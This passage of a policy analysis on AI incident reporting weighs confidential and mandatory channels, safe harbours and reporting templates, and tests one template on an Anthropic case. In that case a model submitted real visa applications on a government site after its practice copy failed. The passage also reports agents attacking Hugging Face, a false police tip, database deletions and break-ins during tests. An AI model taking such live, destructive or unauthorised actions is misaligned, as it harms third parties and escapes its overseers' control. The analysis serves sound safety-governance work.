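AI could have the same difficulty. Wei and Heim point out that developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and that AI has almost no trade unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. But there are few frontier developers to persuade. If five out of six joined, the recipient would hear from most of the industry, although the one that stayed out might have the worst record.

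In the United States, NIST would be an obvious candidate to receive the reports because it sets standards but doesn't regulate AI companies. Bills in Congress have proposed that it create or study a voluntary reporting system. The Frontier Model Forum has more direct access to the companies, but it represents them, so it would be a poor judge of whether a member had left something out.

Legal privilege could also make companies more willing to share their analysis. A company can already have its lawyers direct an investigation, which may keep the findings out of court. But it may lose that protection if it shares the findings with outsiders, so it has a reason to keep them to itself. US hospitals have a better arrangement, because they can send privileged analyses to a patient safety organisation while the patient's medical record stays available to a court. An AI version could protect the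 developer's analysis and leave the original logs open to investigators and victims.

But confidentiality has drawbacks, and Wei and Heim also found evidence in favour of accountability. One study estimated that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Voluntary reports alone may also leave large gaps. One analysis estimated that 90% of reports in the US regulator's main system for medical products came from manufacturers who were legally required to file them.

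The rules also have to be clear. When US road safety officials were vague about which documents carmakers had to hand over, the companies denied defects and gave misleading answers. One carmaker later recalled vehicles for the problems officials had identified. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

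AI incident reporting will therefore probably need two channels. Companies should have to report serious harm to a regulator that can punish them. They could send near misses to a neutral recipient under stronger protection, since researchers broadly agree that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. This would keep developers more accountable than the Forum's proposal would if they also had to report the worst near misses.

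### Can de-identification work with so few developers?

IAPS suggests removing developers' names from reports that could damage their reputations. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so readers may still be able to tell which one a report describes. For example, "An unreleased model attacked a platform for sharing AI models" would point to OpenAI because the attack is well known in the industry.

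This objection is right for famous incidents, but most near misses never become public, and an outsider may have no other information to compare with the report. A neutral recipient could make identification harder by removing dates and product names, waiting a few months, or combining similar reports. For example, it could write that three developers had found agents using passwords left in settings files, and describe how to test for the problem.

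Combining reports removes detail that an investigator would want, such as the model version and the exact instruction. The recipient should know who sent each report, so it can ask questions and supply the missing detail later if needed. Wei and Heim warn that completely anonymous reports can be less reliable and difficult or impossible to follow up. They also found that most mandatory systems for companies are open or confidential, so at least the recipient knows which company is reporting.

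Where a company can't hide its identity, it needs protection from some of the consequences.

### Would a safe harbour protect negligent companies?

A safe harbour could bar anyone from using a good-faith incident report against the developer that filed it. Critics can fairly object that a careless company might try to escape responsibility by reporting every failure. A victim would then find it harder to win compensation, and the company would have less reason to prevent the next failure.

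The answer is to stop reports from being used against the companies that file them, while still holding those companies responsible for their conduct. A victim could still sue using their own evidence, and a regulator could still demand the original logs. The FAA's promise not to use pilots' reports against them doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could similarly exclude incidents that caused serious harm, and withdraw the protection from a company that reported late, destroyed evidence or failed to carry out a promised repair.

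Companies would also need a reason to report truthfully. IAPS suggests penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and independent auditors to help detect it. For a voluntary scheme, it proposes that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith. The deposit would have to be large to influence companies with billions of dollars in revenue.

If such a law had protected OpenAI's August report, California could still have used Hugging Face's logs, OpenAI's earlier safety promises and any documents it obtained by subpoena. But it would have needed more time to establish what OpenAI had already admitted. That delay would harm the public, and would be justified only if the protection produced reports that would not otherwise exist.

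A safe harbour for confidential reports is most likely to help with near misses. The Hugging Face attack was too serious for a safe harbour limited to near misses, and OpenAI had to say something about it because the victim already knew. But OpenAI could have made a confidential report in late June, when on-call staff saw agents exchanging messages. This was two weeks before the attack, and an outsider who read the report might have asked why the tests were continuing.

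## Do the templates researchers propose ask for enough?

Legal protection might persuade a developer to send in a report, but what other companies learn from it also depends on the questions on the form. Since January 2025, researchers have published three proposals for what to ask, and all three go well beyond the four items California requires.

### Three proposals

CSET's *AI Incidents* (2025), by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, draws on existing AI incident trackers and on reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity to set out components for mandatory reports. These include the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. Dixon and Frase kept the list "intentionally high level", so a regulator would still have to turn it into questions.

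According to Sidhu and colleagues, CSET's technical data would include system cards, model cards and datasheets, in which developers describe their products, models and datasets. These are easy to attach, but the developer usually writes them before the incident, so they can't show which instruction the agent received that day or what had changed the week before.

Agarwal and Nene (2025) propose 30 fields in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*. They compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public collection of AI incidents and controversies, and added six fields that they found in neither. These are the application's version, the severity, the cause, and harm to property, mental health and human rights. The comparison has at least one mistake, since it marks the AI Incident Database as having no links to news articles.

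Eight of the 30 fields are for kinds of harm and one is for causes. Agarwal and Nene also offer a taxonomy for telecoms and power networks, with four causes of failure: AI misconfiguration, predictive maintenance error, security vulnerability and human-related AI error. This taxonomy would suit a power company whose software failed to predict a breakdown, but it is a poor fit for an agent that visits the wrong website.

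Sidhu and colleagues' template, from July 2026, also has 30 fields, and follows five principles:

- Reports should be iterative, with a shared number for the first version and its follow-ups.
- They should be pragmatic, so the first version asks only for what a reporter can reasonably provide.
- They should be "epistemically transparent", which is the reason for the answers "known", "estimated" and "unknown".
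- They should be unambiguous. Instead of asking for the "likely causality", a form can suggest factors to consider, such as the data, the model or a governance failure.
- They should be analysable, meaning that software can read them and researchers can add finer labels later.

| | CSET | Agarwal and Nene | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity | System cards, model cards, datasheets | Application's name, version, technology and developer | Model's name, version, release date and type |
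| Deployment | Context and circumstances | Deployer, purpose, sector and place | Intended and actual use, autonomy, connected tools |
| Harm | Type and severity, including how often it occurs and whether anyone can remedy it | Eight kinds of harm, plus severity | Types, parties affected, numbers of people, economic damage |
| Cause | Detailed categories | One field | Suspected factors, in words and tick boxes |
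| Safeguards | Existing safeguards and policies | No field | One optional field |
| Corrective action | Not mentioned in its summary | No field | No field |

Surprisingly, neither 30-field form has a question about corrective action. The OECD's questionnaire, which members of the public can fill in, has one about actions taken. An engineer who had just read about the Replit deletion would probably want to know first what Replit changed.

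Templates also need separate fields for the product and the model. When a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, the product was Cursor and the model was Claude Opus 4.6. Agarwal and Nene's form would record Cursor's version, and Sidhu and colleagues' form would record Claude's. An investigator needs both because the fault could lie in either.

### Filling in the form for the visa applications

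Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers four categories of behaviour. One is submitting a sensitive form on a real website, as when a model filed 20 visa applications during tests. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved and limited the detail it gave about each case, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. On 10 October, Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quoted a New York Times report that identified the State Department.

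*Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that one visa application dates from May and the other 19 from August. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) confirms that the model filed them after practice environments failed to load.

The table below applies Sidhu and colleagues' template to this event. It draws only on press coverage and the opening summary of Anthropic's report, so a blank doesn't prove that Anthropic left something out. Anthropic could easily complete the eight fields that identify the report and the person filing it, so the table omits them. Asterisks mark required fields.

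| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Start date* | May 2026 | Partly answered |
| Detection date* | By early October, when Anthropic notified officials | Partly answered |
| End date* | Last applications in August; live access off by 9 October | Partly answered |
| What the system did | Submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website | Answered |
| System's role | Main contributing system | Answered |
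| Model name* | A Claude model | Partly answered |
| Model version* | | Blank |
| Release date | | Blank |
| Intended use* | Other: test of an agent | Answered |
| Actual use | Filling in a practice copy of a government form | Answered |
| Deployment configuration | Live internet access; other tools and level of autonomy unknown | Partly answered |
| Known limitations or safety measures | | Blank |
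| Model type and architecture | Large language model; architecture unknown | Partly answered |
| Interaction with other systems | A practice site that failed to load; the State Department's website | Answered |
| Impacted parties* | State Department | Answered |
| Nature of impact* | Unwanted applications, none processed when reviewers found them | Answered |
| Harm types* | Other: none known | Answered |
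| Number of users impacted | Probably none, since this was a test | Partly answered |
| Number of non-users impacted | | Blank |
| Economic damage | No figure; Anthropic calls the real-world impact "minimal" | Partly answered |
| Contributing factors, in words* | The practice copy failed and the live site was within reach | Partly answered |
| Contributing factors, tick boxes* | Possibly model, system and deployment context | Partly answered |

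Anthropic could complete many of the partial answers, since it presumably knows which model it was testing. Other fields would be awkward for any reporter to fill in. The harm question is compulsory but has no option for "none", so a near miss has to go under "other". The list of intended uses includes facial recognition and hiring but not agents. Sidhu and colleagues define the end date as the day the system returned to normal functioning. That definition suits an outage but not the model that filed the visa forms, which had not broken down and may do the same thing in the next test if nobody changed it.

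The boxes for "known", "estimated" and "unknown" appear beside only six fields: the three dates, the two counts of people and the economic damage. The field for the model's version has none, although it is compulsory and a deployer may well not know the answer. Reporters also have no way to record that they know an answer but are withholding it. Anthropic explained why it left out names, and a "withheld" box with a line for the reason would let every reporter explain what they leave out.

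### Would the form prevent a repeat?

The completed form probably gives a developer running similar tests enough information to prevent a close repeat. The developer could let its agents reach only the practice site and end the run if that site fails to load. Anthropic went further. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". EconoTimes describes a narrower change, in which Anthropic switched off "some live web capabilities". A corrective-action field on the form would have made it easier to tell which description is right.

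A travel company whose agent files real visa applications for customers could not use either remedy, because the agent needs the live site. The company might also have a practice mode for testing new versions, and would want to know how likely the agent is to go to the live site when practice mode fails. To estimate that, it would need the number of live applications and the number of test runs, but the form has no field for either. Twenty live applications in 25 runs would be a strong tendency, while 20 in 100,000 would be a rare event.

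The company would also need the wording of the instructions, as the false police tip shows. Anthropic had forbidden Claude Haiku 4.5 to do several things on the websites it visited, such as logging in, buying anything or typing in personal details. However, as Bot Mutiny quotes the report, "the instructions did not rule out form submissions." Another developer could learn from that sentence alone and add a line forbidding them to its own instructions. If the instructions in the visa test had the same gap, the travel company could fix the problem just as easily. But if they did forbid live forms, the model broke a rule, and adding another might not help much.

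The form also has no field for how anyone found the applications. A live application in May could have been a warning, but the model filed 19 more three months later. The detection date shows the discovery was late, but other companies would need to know why nobody noticed in May.

### Evidence with no field

Five of the ten items of evidence have no field of their own on Sidhu and colleagues' form:

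- the prompts and instructions
- the chain of thought
- recent changes to training or deployment
- how often the behaviour recurs
- the fix and the test of it

The form only partly covers four more items. It includes dates but not the sequence of actions, connected tools but not their permissions, and safety measures but not detection. It mentions "organisational context" but not earlier warnings.

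A careful reporter could include all of this in the free-text boxes, but the boxes don't ensure that every reporter will. The Lion Air captain could write whatever he liked in the maintenance log, and he did not mention that the stick shaker had activated.

The gaps are odd because the same paper includes guidelines for companies to record much of this evidence. Under these guidelines, companies should keep the system's inputs, outputs, version numbers and settings. They should also keep a dated log of fine-tuning, deployment approvals, and changes to safety filters and tool access, and store records so that tampering can be detected. Sidhu and colleagues expect reporters to add technical detail in follow-ups "if necessary", but follow-ups use the same form, which has no obvious place for it.

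Some developers may not be able to supply this evidence quickly. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that about half included a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. The others may have one that they haven't published.

### Tick boxes or free text?

The most useful fact about the visa applications is that the practice copy of the site didn't load, so the model used the real one. None of these forms has a tick box that would record this. Under Agarwal and Nene's taxonomy, one person might reasonably choose "AI misconfiguration", because the test environment was faulty, and another "human-related AI error", because staff had left the live site accessible to the model. A reader couldn't tell from either category what to check.

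Free text, by contrast, is hard to search. Someone searching 10,000 reports for every case of an agent moving from a failed test copy to a live system would have to guess how each reporter described it. One might write "sandbox unavailable" and another "staging was down". Agarwal and Nene's 250-word limit for the summary is plenty for the visa applications, but not enough for an event like the Hugging Face attack.

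Frase and Dixon, in *AI Incident Collection*, recommend collecting both structured and unstructured data. Sidhu and colleagues' form does this for causes, with a box for an explanation and nine options to tick. Collecting both is the right choice, mainly because it lets analysts correct the categories later. A taxonomy designed in 2024 would probably not have included "test copy failed, agent used live system". If reporters have described the events in their own words, an analyst can add that label in 2027 and apply it to old reports. If they only ticked "system issue", the analyst can't tell which reports the new label fits.

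### Do different people give the same answers?

Neither Agarwal and Nene nor Sidhu and colleagues report having several people fill in their form for the same incident. The answers would probably differ, since CSET's annotators at the AI Incident Database still disagreed after several rounds of clarifying the definitions. Sidhu and colleagues accept that reasonable people may classify an incident differently, and they see some value in several taxonomies because each can answer a different question.

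Even a simple factual field, such as the model's name, can be filled in incorrectly. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026) attributes the visa applications and the police tip to one model, whereas EconoTimes attributes them to two. Someone who relied on IBTimes UK and knew that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the tip would also name Haiku 4.5 in the incident report on the visa applications. A reader of EconoTimes would leave the field blank. Public databases depend on such articles, although journalists working to a deadline are not a fair test of a reporting form.

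Before asking a regulator to adopt a template, researchers could run a proper trial with little effort by giving 20 people the same file of evidence and comparing the completed forms. They would need to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two people sort 100 incidents into "model issue" and "something else", and each chooses "model issue" 90 times. They would agree on about 82 incidents even if they chose which 90 at random, so agreement on 85 would be very little evidence that the categories are clear.

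### The case for a short form

Every extra question takes time, and some people will give up before the end. This matters most for members of the public, who may not know what a model version is. It also matters for engineers reporting near misses, who have no regulator or injured customer pressing them.

In an invented example, a ten-question form brings in 100 reports, 10 of which contain enough detail to find a cause. A 30-question form brings in only 60, but 25 of them contain enough. The short form is better for spotting new problems, and the long one is better for explaining them. To get real numbers, researchers would have to try both forms on similar groups of reporters and compare the reports.

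The usual compromise is a short first report with a longer follow-up, and Sidhu and colleagues adopt it. Their first report is still fairly demanding, with 17 compulsory fields, including the model's version, the type of harm and the suspected causes. The description of what the system did is not marked as compulsory, which is probably an oversight. The reporter's full name is compulsory, so nobody can file anonymously.

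The other weakness of short first reports is that the longer one may never arrive. A company has good reason to warn others quickly but much less reason to report its own mistakes three months later. CSET recommends an independent agency to investigate what reporters could not know at the time, which would help with this problem but cost far more than a form.

The number of fields is also a rough measure of how much work a form takes. Software could fill in the model's version, settings and permissions from the logs, as it does the date of submission on Sidhu and colleagues' form. One question about why staff ignored a warning could take a week to answer, because lawyers would want to read the answer. A form could also show some questions only when they apply, as the hospital Common Formats do for falls and medication errors. Someone reporting a biased hiring tool would not see the questions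 about an agent's permissions, but Anthropic would have had to answer them.

### Linking the same failure at different companies

The shared number Sidhu and colleagues propose links one organisation's reports about an incident, but not reports of the same failure elsewhere. If another developer's agent filed visa applications on a live site next month, the receiving body would give that incident a new number, and the form has no field for related incidents. A company that reported to both California and the EU could end up with two numbers for one event.

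The AI Incident Database lists the break-ins by Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 separately, as incidents 1627 and 1628. This makes sense for counting, since the victims and the models' actions were different. But according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four of the company's break-ins came from tests that the same partner had built, with the same unintended internet connection. Another customer of that partner would have needed to know this at once, even if it used a different model.

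A report could make such links easier to find by giving a standard identifier for each component involved, including the model, the product and the test environment. Security already has similar identifiers for flaws. Different catalogues use the same CVE number for EchoLeak, even when they disagree about how severe it is. For AI incidents, somebody would have to maintain the list of components, and developers would have to agree to include unreleased models, perhaps under code names.

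Identifiers would not be enough to connect the visa applications with the pharmacy's attempted deletion. The invented pharmacy might use another developer's model, and deleting prescriptions looks nothing like applying for a visa. In both events, a test copy failed while the real system was accessible. Software that compares the wording of reports could easily miss this similarity, for example if one report focused on medicines and the other on immigration. A person who read both would probably notice it, if both reports mentioned the failed copy.
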